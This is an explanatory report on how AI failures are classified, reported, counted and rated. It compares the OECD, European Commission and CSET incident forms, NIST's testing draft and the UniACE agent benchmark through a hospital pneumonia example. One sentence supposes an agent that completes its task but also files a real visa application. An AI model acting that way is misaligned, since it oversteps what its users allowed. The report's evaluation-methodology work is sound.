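Outsiders often cannot see why a system failed. Paeth and colleagues distinguish information that is merely unavailable to the public from information nobody can recover, for example because the system kept poor logs or someone destroyed them. Two annotators reading a news report about the missed pneumonia would have to guess what was in the classifier's training data, and could easily guess differently. The report is more likely to mention that the man's treatment started late, so harm labels may be easier to assign than cause labels.

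People disagree about where failures start even when they have full records. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) had three annotators mark the steps that caused agents to fail. Of the steps that anyone marked, all three annotators marked 16.2%, two marked 27.8%, and only one marked 56.1%. If each annotator marked a similar number of steps, the average Jaccard overlap between two annotators' lists was about 0.31.

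A clear procedure may help annotators agree. In *CodeTracer* (2026), annotators started from the failed test at the end of a run and worked backwards, asking at each step what earlier decision had led to the problem. Two people independently labelled a random 15% of runs, and their agreement on the step where the failure began had a kappa of 0.73. The annotators also wrote the paper, so newcomers might agree less often.

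Harm can also be hard to identify. Paeth and colleagues note that annotators usually cannot observe intangible harm directly, and that it often depends on social norms. It can be unclear whether such harm happened or was only possible. CSET's taxonomy also requires a link between the harm and the AI's behaviour, so annotators must make some judgement about cause before recording a harm. The advantage of harm labels is probably greatest for visible injuries and financial losses, but none of these studies tested that advantage by measuring agreement on harm and cause labels for the same incidents.

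### Comparing narrow and general systems

None of these studies compares agreement on narrow systems with agreement on general-purpose models under one taxonomy. CSET's taxonomy covers both, but Paeth and colleagues give no agreement figures. The studies of traces cover only systems built on language models. Bajaj's sample of 20 incidents includes both kinds of system but is too small to compare them. Even if half the incidents involved narrow systems, agreement on all ten would be compatible with a true agreement rate as low as 74%.

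A study that could answer the question would need to:

1. Collect failures of narrow and general systems on the same tasks, such as pneumonia missed by a classifier and by an assistant, with equally detailed reports.
2. Recruit at least three annotators who did not help to build the taxonomy, and give them all the same training.
3. Have them label every failure independently, at both a broad and a detailed level, with separate labels for harm and cause.
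4. Report the percentage agreement and kappa separately for each kind of system.
5. Have investigators with access to the systems establish what happened in a random subset, to check whether the labels on which annotators agree are also correct.

Matching the tasks matters because public incidents involving narrow and general-purpose systems also differ in other ways. If most of the general-purpose cases were deepfakes, for example, annotators might find them easy to classify for reasons unrelated to the model's generality. The study should report both measures of agreement because kappa could be low even though annotators seldom disagreed, if nearly all of the classifier's failures were false negatives.

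The sample would have to be much larger than Bajaj's. If two annotators agree on about 80% of cases, with 50% agreement expected by chance, the difference between the two kappas would have a margin of error of about 0.22 with 100 failures of each kind. Reducing the margin to 0.10 would take about 500 of each.

Supporters of a single taxonomy would expect similar kappas for narrow systems and general-purpose models, at least for broad categories. Supporters of separate taxonomies would expect annotators to agree less often about general-purpose models, especially on detailed categories. If agreement were equally poor for both, the category definitions would be the first thing to fix.

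## What standardised evaluation would require

Even if annotators agreed on every label, the hospital might be unable to tell whether its classifier or its assistant misses more cases of pneumonia. It would also need to know how often doctors used each system, on which patients, and how the misses were discovered. Standards bodies and regulators have begun to specify such details, mostly in separate documents on testing, documentation and incident reports.

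### NIST's outline for a testing standard

The broadest of these documents is NIST's *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on AI Testing* (2025), which outlines a standard for testing, evaluation, verification and validation. A "zero draft" is a text that NIST writes with public input and gives to a standards organisation as a starting point. NIST plans to send this one, through an American committee, to the joint AI subcommittee of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). After that, NIST will have no more influence than a typical contributor.

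The standard would apply to every sector and every type of AI system, including both the classifier and the assistant. It can be this broad because it prescribes no methods. NIST explains that the field is developing too rapidly for technical detail, so it proposes a framework for choosing and documenting evaluations, and lists current methods in an appendix. The standard would therefore standardise vocabulary and some documentation, but it would not set a list of categories or a test procedure, so it would not by itself make two laboratories' error rates comparable.

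The outline defines four terms:

| Term | Meaning | Example from the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| **Evaluation** | Determining, by a documented method, how far a system meets defined criteria | Comparing several vendors' classifiers before buying one |
| **Verification** | Checking that a system meets the specifications its makers built it to | Checking that the classifier flags at least 95% of pneumonias, as the contract requires |
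| **Validation** | Checking that a system meets the requirements of its intended use | Checking that the classifier helps this hospital's doctors with this hospital's patients |
| **Testing** | Measuring defined characteristics by a strictly specified, repeatable procedure | Running the classifier on 1,000 X-rays with known diagnoses |

Evaluation is the general term. Verification and validation are evaluations with particular goals. Testing is one of several evaluation methods, which also include interviewing users.

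An engineer can verify a system only against a specification. They can verify the 95% figure without visiting the hospital. For the assistant, they can verify only what somebody has specified, such as a rule that it never gives patients a diagnosis.

Validation requires knowing the system's intended use, and NIST adds that evaluators must also know the context and the requirements of the organisation using it. Suppose the classifier flags 95% of pneumonias overall but only 70% in people with chronic lung disease. It passes verification, but it may fail validation at a hospital that mostly treats such patients.

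A general-purpose model's developer may not know that a hospital will use the model to read X-rays, and so cannot validate it for that purpose. The hospital knows the purpose but not how the developer built the model. NIST treats this split in knowledge between developers and users as an obstacle to evaluation. One sensible arrangement is for the developer to verify the model and the hospital to validate the assistant it has set up. The four terms therefore apply to both kinds of system, but for a general-purpose model a standard must also specify which organisation does which part.

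According to the outline, some systems are easier to evaluate than others. It describes supervised learning, in which a system learns from labelled examples (as most image classifiers do), as relatively mature, with well-established methods. Methods for AI as a whole are "in considerable flux". This difference helps explain why the Frontier Model Forum asked for separate guidance on advanced models. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2025), a business association, asked in its comments for more guidance on agents, sector-specific examples, continuous monitoring after deployment and a standard classification of severity and risk. Guidance for agents and sectors would add specific detail to a common framework, much as supporters of a shared upper layer propose for failure categories.

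Progress on the testing draft has been slow. NIST invited comments on the outline until September 2025 and still listed the draft as an outline at the end of July 2026. The companion draft is further along. NIST published a first version in July 2026, with templates that developers can use to describe their models and datasets to the public. It lists fields that the documentation should or could include. NIST took comments until 16 September for a revision that it said might be the last. If developers adopt these templates, the hospital's incident report could refer to a model's documentation instead of describing a model the hospital did not build.

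### What incident reports record

Three proposals show what a common incident report might contain. Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025) present the OECD's framework in *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*. They collected 88 possible criteria from four sources, including the AI Incident Database and a portal for product recalls. They kept the 10 that appeared in at least three sources and added 19 to fill gaps, for a total of 29. The European Commission's *Incident Report for Serious Incidents under the AI Act (High-risk AI systems)* (2025) is a draft form for reporting to national authorities. Dixon and Frase (2025) propose components for a mandatory reporting system in *AI Incidents*, a brief for CSET.

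| | OECD | European Commission | CSET |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Timeline** | Date of first known occurrence | Start, end and detection, and when the maker realised it had to report | First and last known dates |
| **System** | Name, version, task and level of autonomy | EU database number, intended purpose, serial number and software version | Purpose, plus documentation of the system, model and data |
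| **Cause** | The AI's role, from a list that includes "direct cause" and "human error" | Free text, with root causes in the final report | Technical factors and other factors, recorded separately |
| **Harm** | Seven types and "other" | Seven classes of serious incident and "all other reportable incidents" | The OECD's seven types |
| **Severity** | Five steps, from "hazard" to "disaster" | No scale | Seven factors, but no overall rating |
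| **People affected** | Number, if applicable | Estimated number of users | Estimated number of people harmed |
| **Total uses** | Not recorded | Not recorded | Not recorded |

Only seven of the OECD's criteria are mandatory: a title, a description, the AI's role, details of the person reporting, supporting material, severity and type of harm. A patient or journalist could supply all of these, which should encourage reports. But the date, system name and version are optional. Without them, an analyst can't plot incidents over time or tell whether two reports concern the same product.

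The Commission's form allows for initial, follow-up and final reports, so a provider can report a death before it knows the cause. Sidhu and colleagues point out that the form does not define its dates. The "end date" could be the day someone fixed the system or the day the harm stopped, and these might be months apart if a patient recovers slowly.

The three proposals are closest on harm, and fields that describe the event generally suit both narrow and general systems. Dates, places, injuries and the steps people took afterwards mean the same thing whether a classifier or an assistant missed the pneumonia. Fields that describe the system are harder to share:

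- **Intended purpose.** A sentence is enough for the classifier. For a general-purpose model, the honest answer may be "many things", which doesn't help an investigator. The reporting template that Sidhu and colleagues propose has a second field for how people were using the system at the time.
- **Task.** The OECD lists eight kinds of task. The classifier fits "recognition/object detection". The assistant could go under chatbots, content generation or, on this occasion, recognition.
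- **Serial and batch numbers.** These suit a physical device. An assistant that runs on a developer's servers may have neither, and the hospital might not know when the developer changes the underlying model.
- **Training data.** The classifier's manufacturer should be able to describe its data. The hospital would have to ask the model's developer about the assistant's.

A common form still needs fields that describe the system, because analysts need to separate one kind of system from another. TIME reports that the AI Incident Database groups technologies from autonomous vehicles to chatbots without a comprehensive structure. Mylius, who helped build the automatic classifier for the database's incidents, told the magazine that this makes trends very difficult to see. Recording the task a system was performing when it failed would let analysts compare all systems that read X-rays, whether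 narrow or general-purpose.

Forms also need a way to record uncertainty. Paeth and colleagues consider uncertainty about causes, severity and technical details unavoidable in incident reports. In Sidhu and colleagues' template, reporters mark dates and numbers as known, estimated or unknown. They can also fill in the system fields separately for each system involved.

### Counting failures

Anyone counting failures must first decide what to count. Suppose that a fault in one model makes the assistants at 50 hospitals invent earlier scans, 10 times at each hospital. The model's developer might record one fault, a regulator 50 affected hospitals and a patient group 500 false reports, and all three totals would be correct. Sidhu and colleagues list as an open problem whether a recurring failure is one incident or many, and how to count harm from one model across many deployments.

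A standard should require a stated *unit of analysis*, which could be the model, the system (the model with its instructions, tools and safeguards) or the deployment (the system as one organisation uses it). The choice affects what a test covers. NIST gives the example of an organisation that wants to know whether its AI system is secure but evaluates only the model, overlooking the infrastructure around it. For incidents, the simplest solution is to record the model version, the system and the deployment for every event, with an identifier for each, so that analysts can count events at any level.

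#### Why raw counts mislead

The next requirement is a count of uses. Suppose the hospital compares its two systems over a year:

| | Classifier | Assistant |
|---|---|---|
| **X-rays read** | 20,000 | 1,000 |
| **Patients with pneumonia** | 1,000 | 250 |
| **Missed pneumonias** | 40 | 10 |
| **Misses per X-ray** | 0.2% | 1.0% |
| **Misses per patient with pneumonia** | 4% | 4% |

The classifier looks four times worse than the assistant if the hospital compares raw counts of missed pneumonia cases, but the assistant looks five times worse when those misses are divided by the number of X-rays each system read. Both systems miss the same share of patients with pneumonia, which is the fairest comparison because a system can miss pneumonia only in someone who has it. For false alarms, the hospital should divide by the number of patients without pneumonia.

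Trends in failure counts can mislead in the same way. If doctors use the assistant three times as much next year and it misses twice as many pneumonias, its miss rate will have fallen by a third, provided the share of patients with pneumonia stays the same.

None of the three proposals includes the total number of uses. The OECD's "breadth of deployment" runs from a pilot project to widespread use across sectors or countries, which is too coarse for calculating a rate. Dixon and Frase define "exposed population size", despite its name, as an estimate of the number of people adversely affected rather than the number at risk, so it would help someone judge the scale of the harm but not its likelihood.

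The person who files an incident report often can't know how many times the system was used. A patient whose pneumonia the assistant missed doesn't know how many X-rays it read that year. It would make more sense for hospitals and developers to publish usage figures separately, perhaps every month, and for analysts to match them to the incidents.

Those figures are harder to produce for a general-purpose model. An X-ray is a natural unit for the classifier, but a use of the assistant might be a message, a conversation or a finished task. If the hospital divides missed pneumonias by all the assistant's conversations, the rate will fall whenever staff use the assistant to write more letters. The hospital needs to count only conversations about X-rays, so it has to classify successful uses as well as failures.

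The number of recorded failures also depends on how people look for them. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. A company that counted only automatic alerts could have missed more than a third. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) identifies seven ways in which reporting systems differ, including enforcement and whether reporters are anonymous. If a country made voluntary reporting compulsory, its total would probably rise even if its AI systems were no worse. A standard record should therefore state the reporting rules that applied when it was filed.

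### Rating severity

Failure totals also need a severity scale, because two missed pneumonias are worse than 100 spelling mistakes in a hospital's reports. The OECD's scale has five steps: "hazard", "serious hazard", "incident", "serious incident" and "disaster". They combine how severe the harm is with whether it happened. A reporter might choose "serious hazard" for a mistake that would have killed a patient if a radiologist had not caught it, and "incident" for one that made another patient cough for an extra day. An analyst who treats the steps as a ranking would then rate the extra day of coughing as worse than the potentially fatal mistake that was caught.

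Separate ratings for actual and potential harm would solve this problem. They would also make near misses more useful. Near misses resemble incidents in everything except the outcome and can show what prevented the harm, which is why Dixon and Frase want them reported.

The Commission's form has no severity scale, presumably because it covers only serious incidents. Dixon and Frase list seven factors that affect severity, including how long the harm lasted, whether anyone can put it right, and whether people could challenge the system's output or opt out. They leave a rating scale to later work because judgements of severity vary with the social and legal context.

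A scale for physical harm, with steps such as "needed extra treatment", "permanent injury" and "death", is easier to write than one for harm from false statements. A false statement about someone's medical history has no obvious place on the physical scale. A standard could have a separate scale for each type of harm, with worked examples, but people would still have to agree on how to compare the scales before adding up a total.

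### Repeated trials and version numbers

If the hospital runs the classifier twice on the same X-ray, it will normally get the same answer. The assistant may find the pneumonia once and miss it the next time. Suppose it misses the pneumonia on one particular X-ray 20% of the time. A single trial would find nothing wrong in four cases out of five. The chance of seeing at least one miss in n independent trials is:

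1 − 0.8^n

A test of an AI assistant should repeat each question and report how often each answer occurred. NIST likewise expects evaluators to rely often on probabilistic findings, and wants them to document how uncertain their results are and how far they generalise.

Repeating a test on the same cases can't replace testing a varied sample. If an AI assistant reads 100 patients' X-rays 10 times each, the hospital has 1,000 answers about only 100 patients. The hospital should report both numbers, or readers may think the test covered far more kinds of patient than it did.

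Each record also needs to include the version of the taxonomy that the annotator used. The hospital's "missed finding" category covered fewer cases in 2027 than in 2026, and a comparability ratio can correct for this only if analysts know which records to apply it to. None of the three proposals has a field for the taxonomy version. The Commission's form has a version number, 1.0.0, but it identifies the form, not the definitions an annotator followed.

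Test results also need a version number for the set-up. NIST notes that evaluation results are time-bound because AI systems and the environments they work in can change.

### A shared failure list for agents

A partial standard already exists for agents. *UniACE* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) moved seven benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) covering 24 subject areas into a single set-up and tested 15 models in it, with more than 400,000 runs in total. Each benchmark kept its own tasks and definition of success. The researchers standardised the *harness*, the software that gives a model its instructions, carries out its requests to use tools and decides when to stop.

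The harness can change which model scores higher. With a benchmark's original software, GPT-4o completed 61.2% of customer service tasks for an online shop and GPT-3.5 Turbo completed 20.0%. With the common harness, GPT-4o completed 28.7% and GPT-3.5 Turbo completed 55.7%. Both models are old, but the reversal is a good reason to attribute a failure rate to the model and its harness together.

The test environment also affects scores. On web search tasks, one small Qwen model scored 24.5% with the live web and 59.0% with saved pages. Some live pages had disappeared or blocked the agent, and an evaluator could easily have mistaken these problems for failures of the model. The researchers caution that saving the pages also changed what information the model could find, so the gap does not measure the effect of unreliable websites alone.

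UniACE sorts the failures from every benchmark into the same six categories:

| Group | Category | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| **Decision** | Parsing failure | The output breaks the required format, so the software cannot read it |
| | Tool invocation error | The agent calls a tool that does not exist or gives it invalid settings |
| | Reasoning deficit | The action is valid in form but does not make sense for the goal |
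| **Execution** | Iteration limit exceeded | The agent runs out of permitted steps |
| | Context overflow | The record of the task grows too long and the software cuts it |
| | Timeout | The agent runs out of time |

The list is specific enough to distinguish some models. Parsing failures made up 37.8% of the labels for DeepSeek-V3.2, so an engineer might start by simplifying the output format. Running out of steps made up 32.4% of the labels for GPT-5 mini. But "reasoning deficit" made up 71.6% of the labels for Qwen3-235B and about half of those for GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash. That category gives an engineer no more help than "lack of capability or robustness" in the MIT taxonomy.

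UniACE also shows how one kind of failure can hide another. When Zhu and colleagues moved a safety benchmark to the common harness, the share of interactions rated safe fell from 31.2% to 21.0% for Llama 3.1 70B. From the runs, they suggest that formatting errors had previously blocked some unsafe actions. Someone who looked only at parsing failures would have considered the new harness an improvement.

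Several limits keep UniACE from being a general standard. It covers only agents built on language models, and most of its categories do not apply to a pneumonia classifier, which calls no tools and takes no steps. It labels only runs that failed by the benchmark's own criterion, so an agent that completed its task but also filed a real visa application along the way could go unlabelled. A language model assigns the labels, so their accuracy depends on how well that model classifies failures.

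The percentages are also easy to misread. A failed run can have several labels, and Zhu and colleagues report each category's share of all labels, not of all runs. Suppose each failed run has one label. A model that fails 10 times, always through a reasoning deficit, has a 100% share for that category. A model that fails 100 times, 50 of them through a reasoning deficit, has a 50% share, although it made five times as many reasoning errors. The execution categories also depend on the test's settings. UniACE allows each agent 20 steps, and a higher limit would turn some "iteration limit" failures into successes and others into different failures.

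### One record for the X-ray case

The hospital could combine these requirements in a single record. The doctor consulted both systems about the same man, so this is one incident with two systems involved. Suppose that the doctor believed them both, and that the man started treatment three days late and got worse. With invented details, the part of the record that describes the incident might be:

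| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| **Report** | Incident 147, follow-up report, filed under the hospital's compulsory reporting rule |
| **Dates** | Failure on 2 March 2026 (known), detected on 5 March (known) |
| **Person affected** | One patient, who used neither system himself |
| **Harm** | Physical: late treatment, after which his condition got worse (known) |
| **Severity** | Actual: needed extra treatment. Potential: death |
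| **Other factors** | The doctor did not check whether an earlier scan existed (known) |
| **Taxonomy** | Hospital failure list, version 2.0 |

None of these fields depends on the kind of system. The hospital then fills in a second set of fields for each system:

| Field | Classifier | Assistant | Needs local codes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Unit of analysis** | Deployment at this hospital | Deployment at this hospital | No |
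| **Version** | 3.1 (known) | 1.4 (known), underlying model version (unknown) | No |
| **Actual use** | Flagging pneumonia on a chest X-ray | Reading the same X-ray for a doctor | No |
| **Compared with** | Radiologist's diagnosis | Radiologist's diagnosis and the patient's file | No |
| **Failure family** | Missed finding | Missed finding, invented information | No |
| **Detailed failure mode** | Missed pneumonia in a patient over 65 | Missed pneumonia in a written report, comparison with a scan that does not exist | **Yes** |
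| **Cause** | Too few elderly patients in the training data (suspected) | Unknown | **Yes** |
| **Repeated trials** | Missed the pneumonia in 1 of 1 | Missed the pneumonia in 12 of 20, invented a scan in 3 of 20 | No |
| **Uses in March** | 2,000 X-rays, 100 of patients with pneumonia | 300 X-rays, 30 of patients with pneumonia | No |
| **Pneumonias missed in March** | 6 | 3 | No |

The assistant's column lists two failures and may need a third. The assistant also recommended a drug, and someone who knows the patient's history has to judge whether it suited him before the hospital can decide whether to record a third failure.

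The two fields that need local codes are the ones an engineer would use to plan a repair. "Missed pneumonia in a patient over 65" suggests a problem with the classifier's training data, while the assistant's codes suggest a problem with how it writes reports, and perhaps with its lack of access to the patient's file. A shared list could offer broad causes such as "training data", but the hospital can't choose one for the assistant until somebody finds out why it failed.

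A manager deciding between the two systems would use the failure family and the counts. In March the classifier missed 6 of 100 pneumonias (6%) and the assistant missed 3 of 30 (10%). With so few cases, the assistant's true miss rate could plausibly be from about 2% to 27%, and the classifier's from about 2% to 13%. Doctors may also use the assistant mainly for difficult X-rays, which would make it look worse than it is. To find out which system misses a larger share of pneumonias, the hospital would have to run both on the same X-rays, with enough pneumonia patients to narrow those ranges.
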